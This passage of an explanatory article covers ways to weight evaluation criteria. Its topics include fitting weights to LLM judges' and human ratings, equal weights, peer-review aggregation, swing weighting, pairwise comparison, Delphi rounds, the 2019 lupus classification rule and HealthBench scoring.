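| Random variation | The plain sum already comes close to the noise ceiling |
| Coarse ratings | Using the size of each difference improves the predictions |
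| Weights that depend on the question | Separate weights for each type of question improve the predictions |
| Interactions | A flexible formula based on the same criteria does better than any of these sums |
| Missing criteria | Even the flexible formula stays well below the ceiling, until we add new criteria |

We could look for weights that depend on the question by grouping similar questions and fitting separate weights to each group, a method described by Feuer and colleagues. We could look for missing criteria by reading the pairs on which the judge's verdict consistently differs from that of the flexible formula.

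With 2,000 pairs, 20 verdicts on each pair and 30 criteria rated four times per pair, the experiment would take 280,000 requests, far fewer than the roughly 8.7 million per judge that Cao and colleagues used.

Good answers would still tend to be good in many ways at once. We could separate these qualities by editing the answers ourselves, much as Slovic constructed imaginary companies for his brokers. For example, we could write four versions of one answer: accurate and detailed, accurate and brief, inaccurate and detailed, and inaccurate and brief. Accuracy and detail would then be uncorrelated by design, and we could measure whether detail helps only when the answer is accurate. The same edits would reveal a halo effect. If changing a correct date to a wrong one lowers an answer's clarity score, the judge isn't rating clarity separately from accuracy.

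## Learning the weights from ratings

A weighted sum fitted to a judge's verdicts reproduces the judge's mistakes along with its good judgements. If we have overall ratings from people whose opinion we trust more, we can fit the weights to those ratings instead and use the judge only to score the criteria. How well this works depends heavily on the number of overall ratings relative to the number of criteria.

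### The procedure

1. Choose a short list of criteria before looking at the ratings.
2. Have a judge score every item on each criterion separately.
3. Collect overall ratings of the same items, or choices between pairs of them, preferably from other people.
4. Set some of the items aside.
5. Fit the weights on the remaining items, with a penalty on large weights.
6. Test the formula on the items set aside.

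To see why we need the penalty, suppose a reader rates five answers that a judge has scored on two criteria:

| Answer | Correctness | Clarity | Reader's rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 5 | 3 |
| B | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| C | 6 | 6 | 5 |
| D | 7 | 8 | 5 |
| E | 8 | 7 | 8 |

Ordinary regression gives

rating = 1.5 × correctness − 0.5 × clarity − 1

Every prediction is within half a point of the reader's rating, and R² is 0.93. But the formula implies that making an answer clearer lowers its rating, which is hard to believe. Correctness and clarity have a correlation of 0.8 in these answers, so the data contain little information about their separate effects. If the reader had given D a 7 instead of a 5, the weights would have been 1.17 and 0.17.

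Ridge regression, the usual remedy, chooses the weights that minimise

(sum of squared errors) + λ(w₁² + w₂²)

where λ sets the strength of the penalty. With λ = 4, the weights become 0.74 for correctness and 0.08 for clarity. R² on the five answers falls to 0.78, but the formula may still predict new answers better. Suppose the reader now rates two more:

| New answer | Correctness | Clarity | Reader's rating | Ordinary regression | Ridge regression |
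|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| F | 6 | 9 | 6 | 3.5 | 5.2 |
| G | 7 | 4 | 5 | 7.5 | 5.6 |

The squared errors add up to 12.5 for ordinary regression and about 1 for ridge regression. The two formulas differ so much here because F is much clearer than it is correct and G is the opposite, while the first five answers had hardly any such gaps between clarity and correctness.

A penalty that is too strong pushes every weight towards zero, so researchers usually choose λ by cross-validation. For each candidate λ, they predict each fifth of the training items with weights fitted to the other four fifths, then keep the λ with the smallest total error. The criteria should be put on a common scale before fitting, because the same penalty applies to every weight.

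### Reweighting 21 judges

The target of the fit matters more than the fitting method. Cao and colleagues predicted about 82% of a typical judge's choices from its readings on 87 criteria, but the judges' choices matched the reference labels only 66.48% of the time. Predicting those choices more accurately would not have made the judges match the labels more often.

They therefore kept each judge's readings and fitted new weights to the reference labels, separately for each of the 17 datasets. On held-out pairs, average agreement with the labels rose from 66.48% to 71.97%, and all 21 judges improved.

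One dataset, RM-Bench, accounts for a good part of the gain. In the RM-Bench pairs used, the right answer is plain and the wrong one is more elaborate and more formatted. The longer answer was right only 3.8% of the time, so picking the shorter one would match about 96% of the labels. Reweighting raised agreement on RM-Bench from 65.05% to 94.44%, probably because it gave weight to brevity and plainness. The average gain on the other 16 datasets was 3.99 percentage points.

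Agreement rose by 4.98 points on the 11 datasets labelled with human or AI preferences, but by only 1.82 points on the five benchmarks other than RM-Bench. It fell by 2.35 points on JudgeBench, which includes comparisons based on correctness. Kimi-K3, the largest model, matched 93.5% of the JudgeBench labels with its own verdicts but only 80.5% after reweighting, while DeepSeek-R1-Distill-7B improved from 50.6% to 66.9%.

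JudgeBench had only 463 training pairs for 87 weights, so estimation error may explain some of the losses. A strong judge may also work out which answer is correct when it gives its overall verdict, and a sum of separate readings can lose that information. Fitted weights therefore don't necessarily improve on a judge that is already good at the task.

### Fewer labels and fewer criteria

The main alternative is fine-tuning, which uses the labels to change the judge itself. Cao and colleagues compared the two methods on four judges, using LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that updates relatively few parameters. The table shows the percentage of held-out labels that each method matched:

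| Judge | No change | Fine-tuning, 256 labels per dataset | New weights, 256 labels per dataset | Fine-tuning, all labels | New weights, all labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 63.79 | 65.70 | 67.78 | 72.94 | 69.49 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 66.74 | 66.43 | 70.80 | 73.50 | 71.58 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 70.79 | 70.96 | 72.46 | 75.65 | 74.29 |
| Llama-4-Scout | 66.91 | 64.81 | 70.16 | 68.48 | 72.04 |

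New weights did better than fine-tuning on all four judges with 256 labels per dataset, but fine-tuning did better on three of them with all 35,156 labels. We would expect this if the weighted sum is too simple but easy to estimate. Fine-tuning can also change how the judge reads the answers and let priorities vary from one question to the next, but this takes more labels. The researchers ran fine-tuning only once for each judge and number of labels, so the smaller differences may be due to chance.

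Learning weights from very few labels can make a judge less accurate. With 32 labels per dataset, the new weights improved the two smaller Qwen models but slightly lowered the accuracy of the other two judges. In a separate test on three datasets, the gains levelled off after 128 to 256 labels.

Most of the gain came from a few criteria. When the researchers kept only the six with the largest weights and fitted those again, the four judges reached 68.58%, 70.94%, 73.26% and 70.69%, in the order of the table. They kept 71% to 87% of the improvement from using all 87 criteria. With each criterion read in both orders, using six instead of 87 also cuts the requests per pair of answers from 174 to 12. But the six criteria could differ for each judge and dataset, and the researchers found them by fitting all 87 on the full training data. Someone who picked six by intuition might do worse.

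They also gave the judges the same six criteria as a written rubric and asked for an overall verdict. Fitted weights beat the rubric by 1.75 to 2.80 points for three judges and trailed it by 0.07 points for Qwen3.5-27B.

### Correcting a judge's scores

Hashemi, Eisner and colleagues (2024) built an earlier system, *LLM-Rubric*, that used criteria to predict individual people's ratings. They asked GPT-3.5, now several generations old, nine questions about conversations with an IT help assistant. Eight covered criteria such as naturalness, conciseness and citation quality, and the ninth asked how satisfied the user would be overall, from 1 to 4. They then trained a small neural network on 741 sets of ratings from 24 people to predict each person's ratings from the model's answers.

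Correcting only the model's answer to the overall question helped, but the predictions were still poor. Including the other eight questions brought the typical error (the square root of the average squared error) below 0.5 points, about half that of the uncorrected model. So the answers on separate criteria contained information about people's satisfaction that the model's overall score did not. But because the network isn't a weighted sum, its parameters don't measure how important each criterion is.

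Sahoo, Karnuthala and colleagues (2025), in *Quantitative LLM Judges*, went back to simple regression but did without named criteria. A judge writes an explanation and gives a score. Their program converts the explanation into an embedding, a long list of numbers that represents the text, and then predicts the human rating from

weighted sum of the embedding's numbers + weight × judge's score + constant

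The formula returns the judge's original score if the weights on the embedding are all zero, the weight on the score is 1 and the constant is 0, so in principle the best weights can't do worse than the judge. The researchers used a ridge penalty and set its strength by cross-validation.

On a dataset of summaries rated from 1 to 7, the formula used 859 human ratings to cut the mean squared error of a judge called Prometheus from 6.35 to 2.63, but the correlation with the human ratings barely changed, from 0.317 to 0.323. Given these figures, assigning every summary the average human rating would have given an error of at most about 2.9. Most of the improvement therefore came from moving the scores into the right range rather than from better judgements about which summaries were good. On HelpSteer2, a dataset of rated chatbot answers, the correlation rose from 0.197 to 0.295.

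The comparison with fine-tuning was mixed. With Llama-3.1-8B as the judge, the version for choosing between two answers was right 80.0% of the time on one dataset, compared with 72.3% for the fine-tuned judge. On Nectar, a collection of answers ranked by GPT-4, it was right 63.5% of the time, compared with 77.0% for the fine-tuned judge.

A weight on one number in an embedding has no obvious meaning, so nobody can look at this formula and object that it gives too much credit for length. People who only want better predictions may not mind, but they can't use the formula to find out which merits the raters were rewarding.

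### Peer review without assuming a sum

With enough ratings, we can relax the assumption that the verdict is a weighted sum. The organisers of the 2013 AAAI artificial intelligence conference wrote their own rule for turning scores on eight criteria into a recommendation. Reviewers were to give a "strong accept" to any paper with a 5 or 6 out of 6 on at least one criterion and no 1s. The organisers meant this to favour exciting but imperfect papers, but it would also cover a very clearly written paper that was below average in every other way. Many reviewers ignored the rule.

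Noothigattu, Shah and Procaccia (2018), in *Loss Functions, Axioms, and Peer Review*, instead learned the rule from 9,197 reviews of papers submitted to another conference, IJCAI 2017. Each review scored the paper from 1 to 10 on originality, relevance, significance, writing and technical quality, and gave an overall recommendation. They looked for a single function that turns the five scores into a recommendation, requiring only that a paper scoring at least as high as another on every criterion never gets a lower recommendation. The function can be curved and include many kinds of interaction between criteria, but it can't represent a criterion where a higher score raises the recommendation in some cases and lowers it in others.

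The researchers found that technical quality and significance had a large and roughly linear effect. Writing and relevance mattered only at the extremes. Very bad writing hurt a paper and excellent writing helped it, but variation in between had almost no effect. A fixed weight per point would therefore work for the first two criteria but not for writing or relevance. A sum could still describe this pattern if it used curves instead of fixed weights. The researchers plotted the function two criteria at a time, with the other three fixed at their most common scores.

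They also chose to minimise the sum of the absolute differences between the function and the reviewers' recommendations. Ordinary regression squares the differences, which gives reviewers a reason to exaggerate. Suppose one reviewer thinks a paper deserves a 1 and another thinks it deserves a 0. The value with the smallest squared error is 0.5. If the first reviewer reports a 2 instead, the value moves to 1, the score she thinks the paper deserves.

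Their theorem covers a family of error measures and the simplified case in which every reviewer reads every paper and all agree on the criterion scores. Only the sum of absolute differences meets three conditions:

- If all the reviewers give a paper the same recommendation, the function gives it too.
- If one paper's recommendations, sorted from best to worst, are at least as high as another's throughout, it never ends up with a lower result.
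- No reviewer can bring the results closer to her own opinion by misreporting it.

In this case, the function returns the median recommendation for each paper. The second condition fails if we take the square root of each reviewer's summed squared errors and add up the results. For example, if three reviewers give one paper recommendations of 2, 0 and 0 and another paper 1, 0 and 0, the first paper can get a final value of 0.25 and the second 0.30, even though the first had better recommendations.

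*No Agreement Without Loss* (2022) examined modified versions of these conditions and found that some error measures satisfy the first two, but that the protection against misreporting no longer holds. The case for absolute errors is therefore weaker in practice than the original theorem suggests.

When Noothigattu and colleagues applied the function to each review and took the median for each paper, 79.2% of the top papers were ones the conference had accepted, so about 135 of the 649 accepted papers would have lost their places. The researchers believe their selection is better because it reflects the whole community's view of the criteria, but there is no independent measure of a paper's quality to check this against.

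### Equal weights

The strongest evidence against fitting weights is that equal weights often predict just as well. Dawes studied 111 graduate students in psychology at the University of Oregon. Professors who knew the students rated them from 1 (dropped out in academic difficulty) to 5 (outstanding). Dawes tried to predict these ratings from the students' applications, using their Graduate Record Examination scores, their undergraduate grades and the selectivity of their previous college.

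The weighted sum with fitted weights had a correlation of 0.38 with the professors' ratings of students left out of the fitting. With equal weights on standardised criteria, the correlation was 0.48. The admissions committee's own ratings of the applicants had a correlation of only 0.19.

The figure for the committee is weak evidence. The committee's rating scale changed slightly from year to year, so Dawes could use only 23 of the 111 students for that comparison. With so few students, a 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.24 to 0.56, which includes the results for both formulas. All the students had been admitted, so the data don't show whether the committee was right to reject other applicants.

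The comparison between equal and fitted weights is on firmer ground, partly because Dawes found a similar result elsewhere. Fitted weights clearly won, though, on Goldberg's psychiatric patients:

| Prediction | Cases | Criteria | Human judges | Equal weights | Fitted weights, new cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Professors' ratings at Oregon | 111 | 3 | 0.19 | 0.48 | 0.38 |
| Students' grades at Illinois | 90 | 10 | 0.33 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
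| Psychosis or neurosis | 861 | 11 | 0.28 | 0.34 | 0.46 |

The psychiatric data had 78 patients per criterion, and the Illinois data had nine students. Dawes's rule of thumb is that regression needs as many as 15 or 20 cases per criterion before its weights predict new cases better than equal weights do. The rule is only approximate, because at Oregon he fitted the weights on half the students, about 18 per criterion, and equal weights still did better.

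Another advantage of equal weights is that they don't require overall ratings. Dawes describes a 1974 dispute in Denver over which bullets the police should carry. Kenneth Hammond and Leonard Adelman asked policymakers what mattered to them and had ballistics experts rate the bullets on three criteria: how well a bullet stopped an attacker, how likely it was to cause serious injury and how likely it was to harm bystanders. The policymakers couldn't agree on the weights, so Hammond and Adelman made them equal. The city adopted the winning bullet, which was better at stopping an attacker and less likely to cause serious injury than the one then in use.

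The choice of weights had a limited effect, because any sensible weights would have ranked one of the same eight bullets first. For every other bullet, there was an alternative at least as good at both stopping an attacker and avoiding harm, and better at one of them.

### Why accuracy changes little near the best weights

Moving weight between criteria changes the totals less when the criteria are more positively correlated. For example, suppose X and Y are standardised criteria. If they are uncorrelated, the totals X + 2Y and 2X + Y have a correlation of 0.80. If X and Y have a correlation of 0.5, the totals have a correlation of 0.93.

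The rule that gave the accuracy of a judge's formula in the lens model, G × Rₑ, also tells us how much accuracy the wrong weights cost. It holds because the weights from regression leave errors that are uncorrelated with every criterion, since otherwise changing the weights would reduce the errors further. For any other set of weights,

accuracy = R × c

where R is the correlation between the ratings and the best weighted sum, and c is the correlation between the best sum and the one we are using.

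Suppose the best weights for two uncorrelated criteria are 0.6 and 0.4, and R is 0.50. Equal weights give c = 0.98, so their accuracy is 0.49. If the best weights are 0.8 and 0.2, c is 0.86 and the accuracy is 0.43. For small errors in the weights, the loss in accuracy grows roughly with the square of the error. Dawes calls this a "flat maximum", borrowing the term from Detlof von Winterfeldt and Ward Edwards.

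The maximum is flat only if the weights have the right signs. If the best weights are 0.6 and −0.4, equal positive weights give a c of only 0.20, and the accuracy falls from 0.50 to 0.10. The guarantee also weakens as the number of criteria grows, because the best weights can then differ more from equal ones.

### When fitted weights are worth it

Estimating weights from a sample adds error of its own. With k criteria and n ratings, the extra error from fitting k weights, compared with fitting one common multiplier for an equally weighted sum, is roughly

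(k − 1)(1 − R²) / n

as a share of the variance in the ratings. Equal weights avoid this error but lose R²(1 − c²) of explained variance. Fitted weights are better when the loss from equal weights is larger than the error from estimation.

Suppose there are ten criteria and R is 0.50. If c is 0.98, equal weights lose about 0.01 of the variance, and fitted weights need about 680 ratings, or 68 per criterion, to do better. If c is 0.86, equal weights lose about 0.065, and fitted weights need roughly 100 ratings to do better. The number of ratings we need therefore depends on how unequal the best weights are, which we usually don't know in advance.

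A penalty on large weights reduces estimation error, so penalised weights can do well with fewer ratings than Dawes's rule suggests. Cao and colleagues improved all four judges with 256 labels per dataset, or about three per criterion. They compared their method with fine-tuning and rubrics, but not with equal weights, so we don't know how much of the improvement came from fitting the weights.

Equal weights would have been hard to apply to their list anyway. Someone would have to decide whether verbosity, caution and technicality count for or against an answer, and that can change between datasets. The effect of equal weights also depends on how finely the list divides each merit. If it has one criterion for correctness but separate ones for depth, detail, breadth and specificity, equal weights give thoroughness four times as much weight as correctness.

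Fitted weights are most useful when there are many ratings per criterion, when one or two criteria matter far more than the rest, or when we don't know which way a criterion should count. With a handful of well-chosen criteria that all clearly count in favour, and a hundred ratings or fewer, equal weights are a safer starting point. A reasonable compromise is to penalise each weight's distance from the equal weight instead of from zero, so that the weights stay equal unless the ratings are good evidence for changing them. Whichever method we use should predict held-out ratings better than equal weights do.

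### What the weights do not show

When criteria are correlated, fitted weights are an unreliable guide to what the raters care about. In the example with five answers, changing one rating by two points reversed the sign of the weight for clarity. A penalty makes the weights steadier by spreading weight across overlapping criteria, which can make each of them look unimportant. In Cao and colleagues' fits to the judges' own choices, depth had the smallest average weight of all 87 criteria. Yet picking the deeper answer, according to a typical judge's readings, matched the reference label 64.7% of the time. Depth probably got so little weight because the fits gave it to overlapping criteria such as detail and informativeness instead.

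We can reduce the problem by merging criteria that overlap, or by fitting the weights on many random samples of the ratings and seeing how much they change. If the weight on depth is positive in half the samples and negative in the rest, we shouldn't draw conclusions from it, even if the formula's predictions hardly differ between samples.

The weights are not causal effects either. Suppose raters reward evidence, the list has no criterion for evidence, and answers with more evidence are usually longer. Length then gets a positive weight, and the formula predicts the ratings of ordinary answers quite well. But padding an answer with empty sentences raises its predicted rating without making raters like it more, so a model trained on the predicted ratings can learn to pad.

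In other cases the raters do prefer longer answers, and the formula reflects that preference. Choosing the answer that a typical judge scored as more verbose matched 79% of the labels in Nectar but only 27% in PPE Best-of-K, another of Cao and colleagues' datasets. Part of the difference comes from which answers each dataset pairs together. Still, weights fitted to Nectar's labels will reward length partly because GPT-4's rankings did.

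A held-out test can't reveal this kind of bias, because the held-out ratings come from the same raters. Leaving length off the list of criteria doesn't remove the bias, because the weights on detail and completeness will then include some of length's effect. A better approach is to include length when fitting and then set its weight to zero when scoring, which is how LMArena removes the effect of style from its rankings. Someone has to decide that length isn't a merit, because that can't be determined from the ratings.

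### Whose ratings

When raters disagree, the fitted weights may describe none of them. Suppose one rater gives correctness a weight of 0.9 and clarity 0.1, while another has the opposite weights, and both rate the same answers. A formula fitted to all their ratings gives each criterion 0.5:

| Answer (correctness, clarity) | First rater | Second rater | Fitted formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| (10, 0) | 9 | 1 | 5 |
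| (0, 10) | 1 | 9 | 5 |
| (6, 6) | 6 | 6 | 6 |

The formula ranks the balanced answer first, although neither rater would. That may be a good compromise, since it is the second choice of both, but the formula doesn't describe how either of them judges the answers. Similarly, if half the raters like long answers and the other half dislike them equally strongly, the fitted weight for length is zero, even though every rater cares about length.

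One solution is to fit separate weights for each rater, but few raters give enough ratings to do this. The IJCAI reviewers most often reviewed seven papers each, and by Dawes's rule, fitting five weights for one reviewer would take 75 to 100 reviews. Noothigattu and colleagues therefore learned a single function for everyone, though they suggest that a conference could learn a separate function for each group, such as theoretical and applied researchers.

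Hashemi and colleagues had 24 raters, who used the 1-to-4 scale very differently and each rated only about 31 conversations on average. Their network therefore combines shared parameters with adjustments for each rater, so what it learns from one rater also improves its predictions for the others. Cao and colleagues mention a related method from *What's in My Human Feedback?* (Rajiv Movva and colleagues, 2025), which finds interpretable features of answers and learns separate weights for each annotator.

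Separate weights show where the raters differ, but a developer who needs one score must still choose whose weights to use or how to combine them. Pooling all the ratings is also a choice, because it gives the most influence to whoever rated the most answers.

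## Asking experts or models for the weights

Fitting weights requires overall ratings, but there may be too few of them, or the raters may reward qualities that nobody wants rewarded. The alternative is to ask people or a language model how much each criterion should count. These stated weights depend a good deal on how one asks.

### Dividing points and comparing swings

The simplest method is to give an expert 100 points to divide among the criteria. If she gives 60 to correctness, 25 to clarity and 15 to brevity, the weights are 0.6, 0.25 and 0.15. The fixed total forces her to choose, whereas people who rate each criterion separately tend to call everything important. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) analysed a survey in which people rated what they wanted from an AI's answers. Being factual, being helpful and being well written each averaged between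 86 and 90 out of 100.

A serious weakness of dividing points is that the expert can do it without knowing the range of each criterion. Suppose a hospital is choosing between two chatbots. Chatbot A is right 97% of the time and takes 30 seconds to answer, while B is right 95% of the time and takes 2 seconds. The hospital gives 70 points to accuracy and 30 to speed. A program then gives the best candidate on each criterion full points and the worst none, so A wins by 70 to 30.

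The hospital then adds a third chatbot to the comparison, which is right 60% of the time and also takes 30 seconds. B now earns 35/37 of the points for accuracy, so its total is 66 + 30 = 96, and it beats A's 70. Adding a chatbot that the hospital would never buy has reversed the ranking of A and B.

Swing weighting avoids this by asking about specific improvements:

1. Write down the worst and best realistic level of each criterion.
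2. Imagine an answer that is at the worst level on all of them.
3. Ask the expert which criterion she would raise to its best level first, and give that improvement 100 points.
4. Ask her how much each of the other improvements is worth compared with that one.
5. Divide each number by the total.

For medical answers, an expert might give 100 points to going from two serious errors to none, 60 to going from specialist language to plain language, and 40 to cutting the length from 600 words to 200. The weights are then 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. These numbers imply that removing the errors is worth as much as the other two improvements together, and we can ask her whether she agrees. If she would rather remove the errors, 60 and 40 are too high relative to 100.

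If a criterion's range changes, someone has to ask for the weights again. Even then, people in the experiments on range sensitivity adjusted their swing weights too little.

### Splitting a criterion

People also tend to give a criterion more total weight when it is split into parts, which decision analysts call splitting bias. Suppose an expert gives 50 points each to correctness and clarity. She is then asked to weight clarity and three criteria that replace correctness: facts, calculations and citations. If she gives each of the four 25 points, correctness now has 75, although it is no more important than before. A likely reason is that people start from equal shares and adjust them too little.

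The same thing can happen when a language model writes the rubric. *From Structure to Validity* gives two rubrics for a homework question about an article and the book *Hidden Figures*. One has four criteria, one of which covers how the article connects to the book's prologue and first chapter. The other has six, four of which cover those connections or the evidence for them. If every criterion had the same importance score, the connections would make up 25% of the total weight in the shorter rubric and 67% in the longer one.

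One remedy is to set the weights in two stages, first for broad categories and then for the criteria within each. Poeltl, Yen and colleagues (2026) did this for the MBABench-2.0 spreadsheet benchmark in *Evaluating AI Agents on Constructing Financial Spreadsheets Beyond Simple Verifiability*. They sorted 129 criteria into 12 categories, fixed the total weight of each category, and derived each criterion's weight from one of four importance levels. An extra formatting criterion therefore takes weight from the other formatting criteria and not from accuracy. Splitting a category in two could still take weight from the other categories.

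### Pairwise comparison and the consistency check

An expert who finds it hard to weigh ten criteria at once can compare two at a time. In the method that Thomas Saaty published in 1977, she says how many times as important one criterion is as the other. Suppose she says that correctness is 3 times as important as clarity and 4 times as important as brevity, and that clarity is twice as important as brevity. Her answers fill a table in which each entry compares the row with the column:

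| | Correctness | Clarity | Brevity | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 1 | 3 | 4 | 0.625 |
| Clarity | 1/3 | 1 | 2 | 0.238 |
| Brevity | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1 | 0.136 |

With three criteria, we can find the weights by multiplying the numbers in each row and taking the cube root. The products are 12, 2/3 and 1/8, and their cube roots are 2.289, 0.874 and 0.5. Dividing each root by their total, 3.663, gives the weights. This is a shortcut to the principal eigenvector. If we multiply each number in a row by its column's weight and add the results, we get that row's weight times a constant, λ, which is the same for every row.

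Her answers don't quite agree with each other. If correctness is 3 times as important as clarity, and clarity is twice as important as brevity, then correctness should be 6 times as important as brevity, but she said 4. The constant λ measures this. For perfectly consistent answers it equals the number of criteria, k, and otherwise it is larger. The top row gives

λ = (1 × 0.625 + 3 × 0.238 + 4 × 0.136) / 0.625 ≈ 3.018

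The consistency index is (λ − k) / (k − 1), or about 0.009. To judge whether that is large, we divide it by the average index for tables filled in at random, which is about 0.58 for three criteria. The resulting consistency ratio is 0.016, well below the usual limit of 0.1.

Suppose she had instead said that brevity is twice as important as correctness, and kept her other two answers. Correctness then outranks clarity, clarity outranks brevity, and brevity outranks correctness. The consistency ratio rises to 0.63, and the weights become 0.38, 0.29 and 0.33, which are nearly equal because her answers cancel out. She should then reconsider her answers.

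A low ratio only means the answers agree with each other. An expert who ignores the ranges in every comparison can easily pass the check, so comparing swings is better here too. The number of comparisons also grows quickly, and ten criteria need 45.

### Delphi rounds

Several experts will usually give different weights. The Delphi method tries to bring them together without letting the most senior or most talkative person decide:

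1. Each expert answers a questionnaire alone.
2. An organiser sends everyone the median answer, the spread and the reasons people gave, without names.
3. Each expert answers again and may change her mind or not.
4. The rounds end when the answers meet a standard of agreement set in advance, or when they stop moving.

Suppose five doctors give a warning sign 10, 20, 20, 30 and 80 points out of 100. The median is 20, but the doctor who said 80 explains that patients die when someone misses this sign. In the next round, the answers might be 30, 40, 40, 45 and 70. The change is useful if her reason convinced the others. But people also move towards the median because they are tired of filling in questionnaires, and agreement reached that way doesn't make the weights better.

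### How experts weighted the signs of lupus

Systemic lupus erythematosus is a disease in which the immune system attacks the body's own tissues. It can affect almost any organ, and two patients may have no symptoms in common, so researchers need a rule for deciding who belongs in a lupus trial. The American College of Rheumatology's 1982 rule required any four of 11 criteria, so a kidney disorder counted the same as mouth ulcers. In 2019 the college and the European League Against Rheumatism replaced it with a weighted rule, which *New Criteria for Lupus* (Aringer, Leuchten and Johnson, 2020) explains item by item.

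The organisers collected possible criteria through an international Delphi exercise, a survey of patients and data on people with early lupus. They shortened the list through more Delphi rounds and structured group meetings. A panel of 17 experts contributed 164 real cases and ranked 20 of them by how likely each was to be lupus. The panel set weights using multicriteria decision analysis, the family of methods that includes swing weighting and pairwise comparison. The organisers then adjusted the weights and the threshold using data on 1,001 people, and tested the result on another 1,270.

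The final rule has four parts:

- The patient must have tested positive for antinuclear antibodies, which attack the contents of the cell's nucleus. This is a gate, because no other finding counts without it.
- A finding counts only if lupus is the most likely explanation for it.
- Findings are worth 2 to 10 points and belong to ten domains, such as skin, blood and kidneys. Only the highest-scoring finding in each domain counts.
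- A total of 10 points is enough.

For example, a patient with the antibodies might have these findings:

| Finding | Domain | Points | Points that count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Butterfly-shaped rash on the face | Skin and mouth | 6 | 6 |
| Discoid (scarring) rash | Skin and mouth | 4 | 0 |
| Mouth ulcers | Skin and mouth | 2 | 0 |
| Low platelet count | Blood | 4 | 4 |
| Low white cell count | Blood | 3 | 0 |

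A plain sum would give 19 points, but under this rule the patient has exactly 10. With the skin findings alone, the plain sum would be 12 and the actual score 6, so the patient would not qualify. Aringer and colleagues count only the highest item because findings in the same domain tend to occur together, and because two skin findings could otherwise be enough to qualify. The rule also means that dividing a rash into three kinds can't raise the maximum that skin can contribute.

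Two measures describe how well such a rule works. Sensitivity is the share of people with lupus whom it includes, and specificity is the share of people without lupus whom it leaves out. On the 1,270 test cases, the results were:

| Criteria | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| 1997 version of the older rule | 82.8% | 93.4% |
| 2012 criteria from another group | 96.7% | 83.7% |
| 2019 weighted criteria | 96.1% | 93.4% |

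The 2019 rule matched the better of the two older rules on specificity and came within a percentage point of the better one on sensitivity. We can't credit the weights alone for this, because the gate, the domains and several definitions changed at the same time. Lupus also has no definitive test, so accuracy here largely means agreement with doctors' diagnoses.

Later tests on children gave mixed results. *Validation and optimization of classification criteria for childhood-onset systemic lupus erythematosus* reports a sensitivity of 95.3% and a specificity of 97.8% in a Chinese sample, where the best threshold was again 10. *Evaluation of the classification performance and cost-effectiveness of classification criteria in children* reports 84% and 89%, the same as for the 1997 rule, which weights its criteria equally.

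Some of the points look odd next to the data. Aringer and colleagues quote how common several findings were in the patients used to develop the 2012 criteria:

| Finding | People with lupus | People without lupus | Points in 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arthritis | 79% | 56% | 6 |
| Mouth ulcers | 44% | 8% | 2 |
| Hair loss without scarring | 32% | 4% | 2 |
| Inflamed lining of the lungs or heart | 35% | 3% | 5 or 6 |

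Hair loss was eight times as common in people with lupus as in the others, while arthritis was only 1.4 times as common. Yet arthritis gets three times as many points. This may be justified, because the 2019 rule ignores joint problems when another disease explains them better, which could remove many of the 56%. But the experts may also have given arthritis extra weight because it needs treatment, regardless of how well it identifies lupus, so anyone who asks for weights has to specify their purpose.

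### Points from physicians in HealthBench

The HealthBench benchmark tests language models on conversations about health. Physicians write separate criteria for each conversation and give each criterion points based on how important they think it is. According to *Safety-Preserving Medical LLM Fine-Tuning via Bilevel Data Selection* (2026), a criterion can be worth anything from −10 to 10 points except 0. Negative points are penalties.

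A language-model judge decides whether the answer meets each criterion. Each conversation's score is the usual share of the available points, but penalties can make it negative. The final result is the average score over all conversations, raised to 0 if it is negative. Averaging first makes penalties count for more. If a model scores −0.4 on one conversation and 0.8 on another, its average is 0.2. Raising the negative score to 0 before averaging would give 0.4.

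Writing criteria for each conversation lets the weights depend on context, so advice to call an ambulance can be worth 10 points in one case and nothing in another. But a criterion's share of the score also depends on the total points available. A 10-point criterion is half the score if the conversation has 20 points available and a sixth if it has 60. A physician who gives every criterion 10 points has chosen equal weights, perhaps without meaning to.

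### Weights from language models

Physicians are expensive, so many developers ask a language model for the weights. Two studies from 2026 seem to disagree about whether this helps.

*Not All Criteria Matter* used a simplified form of pairwise comparison. GPT-4.1 only had to pick which of two criteria was more important for the question, or answer that neither was. The researchers asked about each pair in both orders and treated the criteria as equal if the answers conflicted. They entered every clear preference in the table as the same fixed ratio, such as 2. If the consistency ratio was too high, they showed GPT-4.1 its earlier reasons and had it compare all the pairs again.

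The researchers kept the criteria and the pass/fail decisions the same and changed only the weights. The table shows how often the answer with the higher total was the one that the benchmark labelled as better, in per cent:

| Benchmark | Equal weights | Numbers from the model | Importance labels | Less weight for overlapping criteria | Pairwise comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RubricBench | 77.1 | 77.8 | 78.2 | 78.0 | 79.5 |
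| ResearchQA | 58.3 | 58.9 | 60.4 | 61.0 | 61.2 |
| JudgeBench | 76.2 | 77.0 | 76.3 | 77.2 | 78.3 |
| RM-Bench (chat) | 74.0 | 73.1 | 76.0 | 76.0 | 76.9 |
| RewardBench (hard chat) | 80.5 | 80.2 | 81.6 | 81.5 | 81.8 |
| RewardBench 2 (precise instructions) | 72.0 | 72.3 | 74.6 | 74.4 | 76.2 |

The study's headline gain of 5.79% is a relative increase over the accuracy with equal weights. In percentage points, the largest gain is 4.2 and the average is 2.6. Asking the model directly for numerical weights raised accuracy by only 0.2 points on average and lowered it on two benchmarks. Using labels like those of Gunjal and colleagues, such as "Essential" and "Optional", raised accuracy by 1.5 points.

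The column for overlapping criteria is the most surprising. That method reduces the weight of criteria that tend to pass and fail together, without any estimate of their importance, and it still gained 1.7 points. So a good part of the benefit of better weights may come from not giving credit twice for the same thing.

When GPT-4.1 compared all the pairs in one request instead of separately, accuracy on JudgeBench fell from 78.3% to 75.8%, slightly below the accuracy with equal weights. Separate requests make the method expensive, since ten criteria need 90 of them for each question. The gains were also smaller when some other models made the pass/fail decisions. On RM-Bench, two of the five gained less than a point.

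The researchers chose the fixed ratio separately for each benchmark, which could inflate the results slightly, although every ratio of 2 or more that they tried beat the strongest competing method on average. The fixed ratio also limits how much the weights can differ. If it is 2, no criterion can get more than 2 × 2 = 4 times the weight of another, however many criteria there are. Five trivial criteria can then always outweigh an essential one, so this method can't replace a gate for a fatal flaw.

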